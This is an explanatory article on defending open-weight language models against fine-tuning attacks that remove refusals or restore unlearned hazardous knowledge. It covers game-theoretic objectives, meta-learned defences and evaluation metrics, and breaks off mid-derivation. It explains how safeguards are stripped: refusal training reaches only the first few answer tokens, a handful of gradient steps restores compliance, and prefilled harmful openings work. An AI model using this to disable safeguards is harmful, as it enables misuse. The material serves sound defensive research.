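# Training open-weight safeguards against simulated fine-tuning attackers

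## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and leader-follower games

An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and change. Before releasing one, a developer usually trains in a safeguard, which is a property of the parameters that limits misuse, such as refusing harmful requests or lacking knowledge that would help someone build a weapon. Anyone who downloads the model can train it further, and researchers call it a tampering attack when the aim is to remove the safeguard. In one family of defences, the developer runs simulated tampering attacks on the model before release and adjusts the parameters until the safeguard survives them.

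A failed safeguard matters more when the downloadable model is more capable. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones (models that a company serves only through its own interface) by four months on average. That gap is 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, roughly the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for cyber capabilities, at six to seven months as of October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

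### Weights, gradient steps and fine-tuning

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Its weights, or parameters, are the numbers that define the function. GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training changes the weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on some data. For text, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of about 4.6.

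To lower the loss, the training program computes its gradient: for each weight, how steeply the loss rises or falls as that weight changes. It then moves every weight a little way downhill. In symbols, one gradient step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes.

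Suppose a model had a single weight, with loss $(\theta-3)^2$ and a starting value of 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first two steps take the weight to 0.6 and then 1.08, and each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. With a learning rate of 1.1, the weight goes to 6.6, then −1.32, then 8.18, and never settles. Real training repeats the same loop, but it computes each gradient on a small batch of examples and uses optimisers that rescale the steps.

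Fine-tuning is this loop started from a model that somebody has already trained, usually on far less data than the original training used. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write it as a search for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the released weights:

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \sum_{i=1}^{m} -\log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta).$$

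Here $u_i$ is a user's message, $s_i$ is the system prompt that precedes it, and $a_i$ is the answer the fine-tuner wants. The formula does not depend on what the answers are about, so a hospital that wants tidier discharge notes and an attacker who wants compliance with harmful requests both minimise it, but on different data. The attacker also chooses the number of examples, the number of steps and the learning rate.

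Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory for a large model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way that is now standard. Much of a language model consists of matrices of weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each original matrix $W_0$ and adds to it a product of two thin matrices, so that the layer uses

$$W = W_0 + BA,$$

where $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is $d \times r$, $A$ is $r \times k$, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. Only $A$ and $B$ receive gradient steps. $B$ starts at zero, so at the outset the model behaves exactly as before. The saving is large. In GPT-3 such a matrix can be 12,288 numbers on each side, about 151 million in all, while a pair of rank 2 has about 49,000, and Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two can be enough. In total the trainable numbers can come to as little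 as 0.01% of the model's parameter count. Practitioners call the added matrices an adapter. They can keep it as a small separate file or add $BA$ into $W_0$ once and for all, which leaves an ordinary model that runs at the ordinary speed. For a defender this means that tampering does not require the hardware that full fine-tuning would.

### Refusal training

The most common safeguard is refusal training. Developers fine-tune the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people approve of, using a score derived from their judgements. Researchers usually measure how well the safeguard withstands attack by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. This rate depends on the list of requests and on who judges the answers (often another language model), so rates from papers that use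 different requests or judges are not directly comparable.

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) on 100 harmful question-and-answer pairs. The model's attack success rate, measured on 330 harmful instructions with GPT-4 as judge, rose from 1.5% to 76.4% after four gradient steps and to 87.9% after six.

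Their explanation is that refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of the answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions. The base model, which had no refusal training, gave harmful output on 68.6% of the instructions, but on only 2.1% when they forced its answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". Most of the apparent safety therefore comes from the opening words, because text that begins with a refusal tends to continue as one. Similarly, when they supplied the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the refusal-trained models produced harmful content more than half the time.

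Nothing in the training extended the safeguard past the first few tokens of a response. People who write example refusals don't begin with half a harmful answer and then refuse, so training on their examples never covers that case. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once those nearly always open with a refusal, there is almost nothing to penalise later in the response. An attacker therefore only has to change the model's behaviour at the first few token positions. The gradients of the fine-tuning loss are also largest at those positions, which is consistent with how few steps the attack needed.

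Qi and colleagues (2023) point out that standard techniques such as refusal training restrict how a model responds to prompts, but are "not designed to cover" what happens when people fine-tune it. They found that even fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used datasets weakened refusals, though less than fine-tuning on harmful ones, so some people will weaken a safeguard without meaning to.

### Unlearning, WMDP and MMLU

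The other kind of safeguard, unlearning, tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model so that it has nothing useful to offer even if it complies with a harmful request. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the standard test for unlearning. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Each question has four options, so a score of 30% is close to the 25% expected from guessing.

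WMDP is a proxy because a public list of questions about how to make a weapon would itself be a hazard. Experts instead wrote questions about knowledge that is a precursor, neighbour or component of the dangerous kind, and removed anything they judged sensitive. A low score suggests that a model lacks what a malicious user would need, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger, since the model may still be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biosecurity questions they considered too sensitive to publish. The model was about as accurate on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

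Their own unlearning method, RMU, needs two datasets. The forget set holds text on what the model should not know, and the retain set holds text on what it should keep. Training then minimises

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \, L_{\text{retain}}.$$

Both terms depend on the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output. The forget loss pushes the activations on hazardous text away from their old values. The retain loss is the squared distance between the new and old activations on harmless text. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, training with these losses lowered accuracy on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%.

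Low accuracy alone is easy to achieve, because a model with random weights also scores 25%. Researchers therefore also report a test of general knowledge, most often MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. Zephyr-7B's average MMLU score fell from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its accuracy fell sharply on the topics nearest to the forget set, virology and computer security, which honest students and defenders also need.

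The unlearning withstood adversarial prompts in a small test. Li and colleagues ran an automated search for wording that would extract the answers to one biosecurity and one cybersecurity question. The search succeeded on the original Yi-34B model in under 50 steps, but the unlearned version still produced gibberish after 2,500. They set aside attacks that change the weights. They had in mind a company that keeps its model on its own servers and, if a customer's fine-tuning brings hazardous knowledge back, can run the unlearning again before serving the fine-tuned model. They state that their method does not address relearning in downloadable models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) describes both refusal and unlearning safeguards as trivial to remove with a few steps of fine-tuning.

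### Publishing the weights as a first move

A company that keeps its model's weights private has the last move because it can always run unlearning again, and a developer who publishes the weights gives up that move. The standard game-theory model of this situation is the leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. The leader commits to a move, and the follower sees it before choosing their own.

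A cyclist who leaves a bicycle outside a station all day can buy one of two locks. The first holds for ten minutes against bolt cutters but only ten seconds against a lockpick, and the second holds for three minutes against either. The thief sees the lock before choosing a tool, so the first lock will hold for ten seconds and the second for three minutes. The first would be better on average if thieves chose their tools at random before setting out. The thief's choice is the best response, which is the follower's most effective move against what the leader has done, within the follower's budget. The cyclist, as the leader, should work out the thief's best response to each lock and buy the lock that leads to the least harm. The same reasoning, applied to weights instead of locks, gives the defender's formal objective.

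Publishing weights closely fits a leader-follower game. The defender's move is public, since the attacker has the weights and can study them indefinitely and practise attacks on copies. The move is also complete, because everything that protects the model has to be in the weights already. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a developer can ship input and output filters with the model, but a user who runs the model can trivially switch them off, and nobody can monitor use centrally.

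A developer cannot take back an open-weight release. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that, according to Casper and colleagues, is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. Attackers can try methods invented after the release on the weights as they were released.

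Modelling the game with one leader and one follower is a simplification. There are many attackers, with different budgets and aims, and the defender doesn't know which ones it will face. Attackers can also share results. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and someone can download one of these without knowing how to fine-tune. The defender should therefore plan for the most capable attacker who is willing to publish.

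The attacker's budget must be limited, or the game has no interesting solution. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, and that a practical defence can only make harmful fine-tuning burdensome. Tamirisa and colleagues accordingly assume an attacker with bounded computing power, giving 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example. They exclude attackers who could use a large fraction of the computing power that the original training took, since those attackers could train their own model without safeguards.

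### Meta-learning and its reversal

To choose weights with the follower's response in mind, a defender has to train for how the weights will perform after someone else fine-tunes them. Meta-learning already offered a way to do this. It optimizes a model's starting weights for their loss after brief fine-tuning, rather than for their current loss as in ordinary training. An inner loop copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy on a task for a few steps. An outer loop measures how well the fine-tuned copy does and adjusts the original weights so that the next copy will do better. Repeating this over many tasks produces a model that can learn any of them quickly, though it may be mediocre at each before fine-tuning.

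The defence keeps the two loops but reverses the aim. The inner loop simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, and the outer loop adjusts the weights so that the attacked copy stays safe. Tamirisa and colleagues, whose defence is called Tampering Attack Resistance, explain that meta-learning trains a starting point close to the optimum for many tasks, while their method trains one far from the optimum for many attackers.

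But "far" has to mean more than ordinary distance, as the earlier one-weight example shows. Suppose the attacker's loss is $(\theta-3)^2$. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so starting the weight ten times further from 3 adds only about ten steps. At a learning rate of 0.5, the attacker lands exactly on 3 in one step from any starting point. No starting point is therefore safe on a simple bowl-shaped loss. Real networks have more complicated losses, and the defender hopes to find a region of weights that still work for everyone else but from which the attacker's gradient steps don't reach weights useful to him, whatever data and learning rate he picks.

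## Stating the defender's problem

Before searching for such a region, a developer must decide what harm to block, which attacks to plan for, what resources an attacker has, and how to score the outcome. These decisions determine what a claim of success means. For example, two developers can both report that a safeguard survived fine-tuning, even if one tested only a single learning rate and the other searched over dozens of settings.

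### What the developer fixes before training

*Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) calls the problem task blocking. The developer wants a model that stays useful for desired tasks but is hard to adapt to a harmful one. The training simulates an attacker learning the harmful task, so the paper assumes that the developer knows this task in advance and has data that approximates it. Someone therefore has to collect harmful material first, which carries its own risk, and the problem as stated excludes misuses that nobody anticipated. The paper leaves the value judgement of which tasks to block to the model's creator.

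An attack is any procedure that takes the released weights $\theta$ and returns altered weights $a(\theta)$. It includes every choice the attacker makes, such as the data, the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of steps, and whether to train all the weights or only an adapter. The set of attacks in scope is $\mathcal{A}$. Henderson and colleagues include both ordinary fine-tuning and searches in which the attacker tries many fine-tuning settings and keeps the best. Tamirisa and colleagues also consider only fine-tuning, so a prompt worded to get a harmful answer from the released model is outside their threat model.

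A smaller set of attacks makes the problem easier, sometimes by leaving out the attack that matters. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) considers a release in which the provider protects a small safety-critical part of the weights, for example by freezing or encrypting it, and the attacker fine-tunes the rest. Its threat model excludes attacks that delete, bypass, replace or retrain the protected part, because these are "substantially more expensive" than ordinary fine-tuning. But whether such attacks can be excluded depends on the attacker's resources, since an attacker who is able to replace the protected part will do so if nothing easier works. A developer relying on such a defence would need separate evidence of the resources required to replace that part.

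*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) points out that the attacker decides how long to train after seeing the weights, so a defender can't stay ahead by training for longer before release. This makes it hard to set the attack budget that a safeguard should withstand. The paper cites earlier advice on testing defences by Carlini and colleagues, who observed that an attacker who can run 100 iterations can nearly always run 1,000. The same applies to fine-tuning steps. If a developer trains against 64-step attacks and then declares 100 steps to be the attacker's limit, that limit reflects the developer's own compute budget. It would be better to start from how much compute the attackers of concern could afford.

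Finally, the developer needs both a safety metric and a capabilities metric, since a model with random weights would score well on safety. For unlearning, Tamirisa and colleagues' safety metric is the error rate on hazardous-knowledge questions, which should stay high after an attack. Their capabilities metric is accuracy on MMLU, excluding subjects close to the hazardous one. For refusals, the safety metric is one minus the attack success rate, and the capabilities metric is the score on MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model grades.

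### The worst case over the attacker's options

Let $H$ be a model's harmful performance, such as its accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions, and let $\mathcal{A}$ contain only the attacks within budget. The leader's problem is then

$$\min_{\theta} \Big[ \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} H\big(a(\theta)\big) + \lambda \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) \Big].$$

For each candidate $\theta$, the inner maximum is the attacker's best response, meaning the most harmful performance that any attack in the set can reach from those weights. The developer looks for the $\theta$ that makes this number small. The retain loss depends on $\theta$ itself because honest users receive the released model, not the attacked one, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the developer gives this loss relative to the harm an attacker can achieve.

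This is a bilevel optimisation problem, meaning that its objective depends on the solution of another optimisation problem inside it. Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Disciplined Bilevel Programming*, give the general form, which without its additional constraints is

$$\min_{x,\,y} F(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad y \in S(x), \qquad S(x) = \arg\min_{z} f(x, z).$$

Here $x$ is the leader's move, $y$ is the follower's, and $S(x)$ is the set of the follower's best responses to $x$. In the weights game, $x$ is $\theta$, $y$ is the attack, and $f$ is the harmful performance with its sign reversed, so that minimising $f$ means doing the most harm. Zhu and Boedecker trace such problems back to Stackelberg's games. They also note that solving one exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, and practitioners usually accept approximate solutions that may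 not be the best. A neural network with billions of weights is well beyond the reach of exact methods.

The retain requirement can also be written as a constraint. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines the goal as the lowest attack success rate after fine-tuning, subject to the model scoring at least $u$ on useful tasks. With a weighted loss, a large enough gain in safety can justify any loss of usefulness, while a constraint rules out every model that scores below $u$. The constraint is closer to how a company would decide whether a model is fit to release, but a weighted sum is easier to train on, and a developer can try several values of $\lambda$ and discard the models that score below $u$.

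The attacks themselves have an older substitute, which the same paper sets out:

$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; L(\theta + \delta).$$

In this version, the defender doesn't simulate fine-tuning but minimises the loss under the worst change $\delta$ to the weights within some bounded set $\mathcal{S}$, such as all changes up to a certain size. Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences by the form of their training objective, and treat this as one template and training on the result of a simulated attack as another. A bounded set covers changes in every direction, including many that no fine-tuning run would produce, but only up to the size the defender picked. A simulated attack covers only the path that its data and learning rate produce, but can follow it much further. Zloczower and colleagues argue that both protect the model only within the limits the defender specified,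 and that an attacker who keeps training will eventually exceed those limits.

### Training on an average of sampled attacks

The objective that Tamirisa and colleagues actually minimise is

$$\min_{\theta} \; \lambda_{\text{TR}} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}} \Big[ L_{\text{TR}}\big(a(\theta)\big) \Big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}} \, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

This objective resembles the leader's problem but differs in three ways. The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$, which is low when the attacked model is still safe, replaces harmful performance, because gradient descent requires a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights and a count of correct answers doesn't. The set $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ contains the attacks that the defender simulates, which are only some of those available to an attacker. Henderson and colleagues make the same substitution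 and call their training set a proxy for the true adversary's. Finally, an expectation $\mathbb{E}$, the average over attacks drawn at random from the training set, replaces the maximum.

The average takes much less compute than the maximum. A defender can estimate the average over the whole set by sampling a few attacks at each training step and taking their mean. A small sample doesn't give a reliable estimate of the maximum, because its worst attack may be far milder than the worst in the set. To find the true maximum, the defender would have to rerun every attack each time the weights changed.

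The drawback of averaging over attacks is that the average can be low even when one attack succeeds completely. In this invented example, a developer has two candidate defences, D1 and D2, which are equally useful to honest users. Three attacks are within the attacker's budget, and the table gives the model's accuracy (in percent) on hazardous questions after each one. Lower is safer.

| Defence | A1 | A2 | A3 | Average of A1 and A2 | Average of all three | Worst of all three |
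|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 28 | 30 | 65 | 29 | 41 | 65 |
| D2 | 45 | 44 | 48 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 48 |

Suppose the developer simulates only A1 and A2. D1 has the lower average, so the developer releases D1 and expects an attacker to reach 29%. But an attacker who is free to choose uses A3 and reaches 65%. If the developer had worked out the attacker's best response to each defence, as the leader in the game should, it would have chosen D2, which limits the attacker to 48%.

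The developer needs both to add A3 to the training set and to use the maximum over attacks instead of the average. If the developer adds A3 but keeps the average, D1 still looks better, at 41% against 45.7% for D2. D1 also looks better under the maximum if A3 is left out, because the worst of A1 and A2 is 30% for D1 and 45% for D2. A weighted average could also have worked, but only if A3 made up more than about 48% of the attacks in training, and a developer who knew to weight it that heavily would already know that it was the dangerous one.

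An average would be the right objective if attackers chose their methods without looking at the weights and in the proportions the defender used in training. But open-weight attackers can inspect the weights, and once one of them publishes A3, the average applies only to attackers who haven't heard of it.

The same gap affects how researchers report results. Tamirisa and colleagues' main biosecurity result is an average post-attack accuracy of 35.2% across 26 fine-tuning attacks, against 70.5% for the undefended model. The average would be about 35% if every attack left the model at 35%, or if 21 attacks left it at 27% and five brought it back to 70%. Distinguishing these cases requires the individual results, which they also chart, and they acknowledge that robustness varied for adapter-style fine-tuning and for some learning rates outside the training range. For a developer deciding whether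 to release the weights, the most successful of the 26 attacks is more informative than the mean. Even that figure is only a lower bound on what an attacker can reach, because an untested attack might do better.

### Training from scratch as the ceiling

A post-attack accuracy of 48% is hard to judge unless we know what the attacker could have achieved without the released model. Henderson and colleagues compare the released model with a randomly initialised one, which is an untrained network of the same kind. An attacker fine-tunes a pretrained model because it takes less data and compute than starting from random weights. Task blocking aims to remove that advantage for the harmful task, and they measure the advantage in those two quantities.

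The data advantage is for an attacker who has only $n$ examples of the harmful task and would find more of them expensive. In the notation used above, with $\theta^r$ for random weights and $D_n$ for the attacker's dataset, it is

$$E^{\,n}_{\text{data}}(\theta) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} H\big(a(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} H\big(a(\theta^r, D_n)\big).$$

Each term is the result of the attacker's best search, with settings chosen separately for the released model and the one with random weights. If the comparison used only the usual learning rate, a defence that merely made that rate work badly would look stronger than it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best attack on an ordinary released model reaches 80% accuracy with 100 examples and the best run from random weights reaches 55%. The data advantage is then 25 points, and a defence that lowered the first figure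 to 56% would reduce it to 1 point. Henderson and colleagues average the measure over different values of $n$ and call a model ideal when the result is zero or less.

With plentiful data this measure stops being useful, since even a random network may eventually learn the task. A pretrained model then saves the attacker computing power. The compute advantage fixes a level of harmful performance $p$ and compares the cost of reaching it:

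$$E^{\,p}_{\text{compute}}(\theta) = C(\mathcal{A}, \theta^r, p) - C(\mathcal{A}, \theta, p).$$

$C$ is the compute the attacker uses, including for the search, to get a model that performs at level $p$. It could be measured in arithmetic operations, training steps or hours. If random weights need 1,000 hours and the released model needs 10, the compute advantage is 990 hours, and a defence that raised the 10 hours to 700 would cut the advantage to 300. Henderson and colleagues study only the data advantage in their experiments and leave the compute advantage to later work.

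No defence can push either quantity below zero against an attacker who considers all his options. He can always delete the weights he downloaded and train a randomly initialised network instead, so the blocked model can never leave him worse off than if he had not downloaded it, apart from the time he wasted on it. A negative value in an experiment means that the simulated attacker could not start from scratch. Henderson and colleagues recognise that he could also reset only part of the network to escape the block, but reply that he loses some of the expensive pre-training he wanted with each part he resets.

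How much protection this ceiling allows depends on the task. In the dataset of professional biographies that Henderson and colleagues used, a randomly initialised model could learn to identify a person's gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples. The pre-trained model therefore gave an attacker almost no advantage for a defence to remove, and they had to replace the pronouns with "they" and "their" to make the experiment meaningful. Expert virology questions are at the other extreme. An attacker starting from random weights would first have to train a network to understand language, which would take close to the resources of the original pre-training. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers with those resources from their threat model. A defence that reached the ceiling on this task would prevent nearly everyone from using the model for this harmful purpose.

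However, training from scratch isn't always the attacker's best alternative. Henderson and colleagues observe that when access to a model is restricted, malicious actors need only one equally capable open model to switch to. This applies to blocked weights too. If the attacker can download a comparable model without the safeguard, he needs only a few steps of fine-tuning, and the defence can at most make him switch to that model.

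### Attackers who need a working model

So far the attacker has cared only about harmful performance. But fine-tuning that removes refusals may also damage the model, and a model that complies but writes nonsense is of little use to someone who wants help with a difficult project. Zloczower and colleagues therefore define a successful attack as one that makes the model comply with harmful requests while keeping its general capability. A defence can work either by preventing the harmful behaviour, which they call anchoring, or by ensuring that the attack wrecks the model, which they call self-destruction.

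Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, include this in the attacker's payoff. Their paper concerns attacks that remove refusals without fine-tuning, but nothing in the payoff depends on the type of attack. For released weights $\theta$ and attack $a$ it is

$$u(\theta, a) = A(\theta, a) - \gamma \, \big[\tau - U(\theta, a)\big]_+ - c(a).$$

$A$ is the attack success rate, $U$ is the attacked model's score on a capability test, and $c$ is the cost of the attack. The brackets with a plus sign mean that the difference counts only when it is positive. The attacker therefore receives no penalty while $U$ stays above their threshold $\tau$, and loses $\gamma$ for every point below it.

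Suppose (the numbers are again invented) that an attacker needs a model scoring at least 6.5 out of 10, and that $\gamma$ is 0.2. A harsh attack makes the model fulfil 90% of harmful requests but lowers its score to 4. With a cost term of 0.05, its payoff is $0.90 - 0.2 \times 2.5 - 0.05 = 0.35$. A gentler attack makes the model fulfil 70% of harmful requests and leaves its score at 7. Its cost term is twice as large, but its payoff is $0.70 - 0 - 0.10 = 0.60$, so the attacker prefers it. A defender who reported the highest attack success rate would report 90%, although the model this attacker would use fulfils 70% of harmful requests.

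With this payoff, the attacker no longer simply maximises what the defender wants to minimise, and ties begin to matter. If $\gamma$ were 0.1, both attacks in the example would pay exactly 0.60, and the attacker would have no reason to prefer either, but the defender would face a success rate of 70% or 90% depending on which he used. Zhu and Boedecker call a bilevel problem optimistic if it assumes that the follower settles ties in the leader's favour, and pessimistic if it assumes the reverse. Muhamed and colleagues use the pessimistic version:

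$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{a \in BR(\theta)} \Big[ A(\theta, a) + \mu \, \big[\tau_D - U(\theta, \varnothing)\big]_+ + C_D(\theta) \Big].$$

$BR(\theta)$ is the set of attacks with the highest payoff for the attacker, and the maximum selects the most harmful of them. This pessimistic assumption is sensible for a defender protecting against misuse, because an attacker who is indifferent between these attacks may choose the most harmful one. $U(\theta, \varnothing)$ is the capability of the released model before any attack. The defender incurs a penalty, weighted by $\mu$, only if this capability falls below a floor $\tau_D$. $C_D$ is the cost of making the defence.

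To use the payoff, a defender would have to know how the attacker trades success against capability and money. Muhamed and colleagues also define a simpler quantity, the capability-constrained attack success rate, which needs only the threshold:

$$\text{CC-ASR}_{\tau}(\theta) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A} \,:\, U(\theta, a) \ge \tau} A(\theta, a).$$

The constrained rate is the best success rate among attacks that leave the model at or above the threshold $\tau$. A defence deters a given family of attacks if this rate stays below a chosen level $q$. In the example, the constrained rate is 70% at $\tau = 6.5$, so the defence would count as a deterrent for $q = 75\%$.

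The threshold depends on how capable a model the attacker needs, so the defender has to guess it. If the attacker's threshold is 4, the harsh attack qualifies, the constrained rate rises to 90%, and the same weights no longer deter that attacker. Someone who wants a long piece of working software needs a model in good condition, but a damaged one may be enough for abusive text or a single dangerous fact. A high threshold makes a defence look better because it excludes less demanding attackers, so a developer should report the constrained rate at several thresholds, including a low one.

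## Self-destructing models and the gradient through a simulated attack

Henderson and colleagues proposed the task-blocking problem along with a training procedure, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC). They call the models it produces self-destructing models. They tried MLAC only on a very small language model, but later defences for large models, such as Tampering Attack Resistance, have the same inner and outer loops.

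### One round of MLAC

MLAC works on a classifier with two parts. A feature extractor with weights $\theta$ turns a text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, the head, turns those numbers into a prediction. The harmful task and the desired task share the feature extractor but have separate heads. The defence has to be in the feature extractor, because an attacker can replace any head with a newly trained one.

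The developer needs a dataset for each task, a set of attack methods and a number $K$ of attack steps. The simulated attacker has two parameters of its own, a harmful-task head $w_h$ and a learning rate $\eta$. Call the pair $\phi$. One round of training then goes as follows:

1. Draw an attack method from the set, for example $K$ steps of fine-tuning with the Adam optimiser.
2. Draw a batch of desired-task examples, a batch of harmful-task examples for each attack step, and one more harmful-task batch to hold back.
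3. Run the inner loop: copy the feature extractor and the attacker's head, fine-tune the copies on the harmful task for $K$ steps, and keep the weights from every step.
4. Measure the harmful loss of each of these attacked copies on the held-back batch, and take the average.
5. Measure the desired-task loss of the original, unattacked model.
6. Update the feature extractor to lower the desired-task loss and raise the average harmful loss.
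7. Update the attacker's head and learning rate to lower the average harmful loss.
8. Update the desired-task head to lower the desired-task loss.

With $\theta_k$ for the attacked copy after $k$ steps, the defender's and the attacker's updates are

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \rho \, \nabla_\theta \Big[ L_d(\theta) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} L_h(\theta_k) \Big], \qquad \phi \leftarrow \phi - \rho_h \, \nabla_\phi \, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} L_h(\theta_k).$$

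$L_d$ and $L_h$ are the desired-task and harmful-task losses, and $\rho$ and $\rho_h$ are the step sizes of the outer loop. The average harmful loss has a minus sign in the defender's update and a plus sign in the attacker's, so the defender raises it and the attacker lowers it. The desired-task loss keeps the defender from raising the harmful loss by ruining the network for all tasks.

Averaging over all the copies also accounts for attackers who stop early. The defender measures the loss on a held-back batch because a fine-tuned model can memorise its training examples without learning the task. The defender therefore trains against the attacker's goal of a model that works on new texts.

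The attacker's head and learning rate carry over from one round to the next. If every inner loop began with an untrained head, the defender could do well merely because $K$ steps are too few to train one. A head that has already adapted to the current features removes that easy win. The learning rate adapts in a similar way. After a single attack step, the derivative of the harmful loss with respect to $\eta$ is

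$$-\nabla L_h(\theta_1) \cdot \nabla L_h(\theta_0).$$

If the gradient points roughly the same way after the step as before it, the step was too short and the update raises $\eta$. If the gradient has reversed, the step overshot and the update lowers $\eta$.

### Calibration against flipped labels

When a harmful task has only two answers, raising the model's loss on it can still leave the correct answers easy to recover. Suppose a model has to identify a person's gender and always gives the correct answer a probability of 1%. Its loss is 4.6, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each answer 50%. But an attacker can reverse the first model's answers and be right nearly every time.

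Henderson and colleagues close the loophole by letting the simulated attacker correct the model's output before the defender measures the harmful loss. The classifier produces one score for each answer, and the program looks for the matrix $W$ that makes the correct labels most likely when it multiplies these scores:

$$W_k = \arg\max_{-1 \le W \le 1} \sum_i \log p\,\big(y_i \mid W m_k(x_i)\big).$$

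Here $m_k(x_i)$ is the pair of scores that the attacked copy gives text $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and every entry of $W$ must lie between −1 and 1. For the backwards model, $W$ can swap the two scores, which lowers the loss from 4.6 to 0.01 or less, so the defender gains nothing from flipping labels.

The correction also caps the harmful loss on the batch at 0.69. Every entry of $W$ can always be set to zero, which gives both answers a probability of one half and produces that loss. The corrected loss reaches 0.69 only when the scores contain nothing that $W$ can use. The correction therefore changes the defender's best outcome from a model that is confidently wrong about gender to one that is uninformative about it.

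### Differentiating through K attack steps

To update the feature extractor, the training program has to work out how the harmful loss after the attack depends on the weights before it. One attack step is

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \, \nabla L_h(\theta_k).$$

Suppose the defender shifts the starting weights $\theta_0$ by a small amount $\delta$. The weights after one attack step also shift by $\delta$, minus $\eta$ times the change in the gradient. For a small shift, that change is $\nabla^2 L_h(\theta_0)\,\delta$, where $\nabla^2 L_h$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. It records how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. The shift after one step is therefore

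$$\big(I - \eta \nabla^2 L_h(\theta_0)\big)\,\delta,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector as it is. Every later step multiplies the shift by another matrix of this form. By the chain rule, the gradient after $K$ steps is

$$\nabla_{\theta_0} L_h(\theta_K) = \Big[\prod_{k=0}^{K-1} \big(I - \eta \nabla^2 L_h(\theta_k)\big)\Big] \nabla L_h(\theta_K).$$

*On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) derives the same product for ordinary meta-learning. MLAC averages gradients of this kind over the attacked copies. An optimiser such as Adam also rescales each step, which makes the formula longer.

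The product measures how much of the defender's shift survives the attack. Along a direction where the loss has curvature $c$, each factor is $1 - \eta c$, so each attack step halves the shift if $\eta c$ is 0.5 and reduces it by 1% if $\eta c$ is 0.01. A defender who follows the exact gradient will therefore make most of the shift in directions where the attack can't easily undo it.

Computing the product takes a lot of compute and memory. The program has to go back through the attack from the last step to the first, which requires the weights from every step. For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian would have 49 billion billion entries, so programs compute its product with a vector without ever writing out the full matrix. That still adds work at each attack step, and Nichol and colleagues advise against differentiating through the inner loop when it has many steps.

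### The attacker's response and the first-order approximation

A common shortcut, the first-order approximation, replaces every factor in the product with the identity matrix. The gradient is then $\nabla L_h(\theta_K)$. The program runs the simulated attack, computes an ordinary gradient at the attacked weights, and applies it to the starting weights. It doesn't need the Hessian or the weights from the attack's intermediate steps.

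To see what this leaves out, write the attacked weights as $\theta_K = \theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the displacement, the sum of all the attacker's steps. The exact gradient splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_{\theta_0} L_h(\theta_0 + \Delta) = \nabla L_h(\theta_K) + \Big(\frac{d\Delta}{d\theta_0}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla L_h(\theta_K).$$

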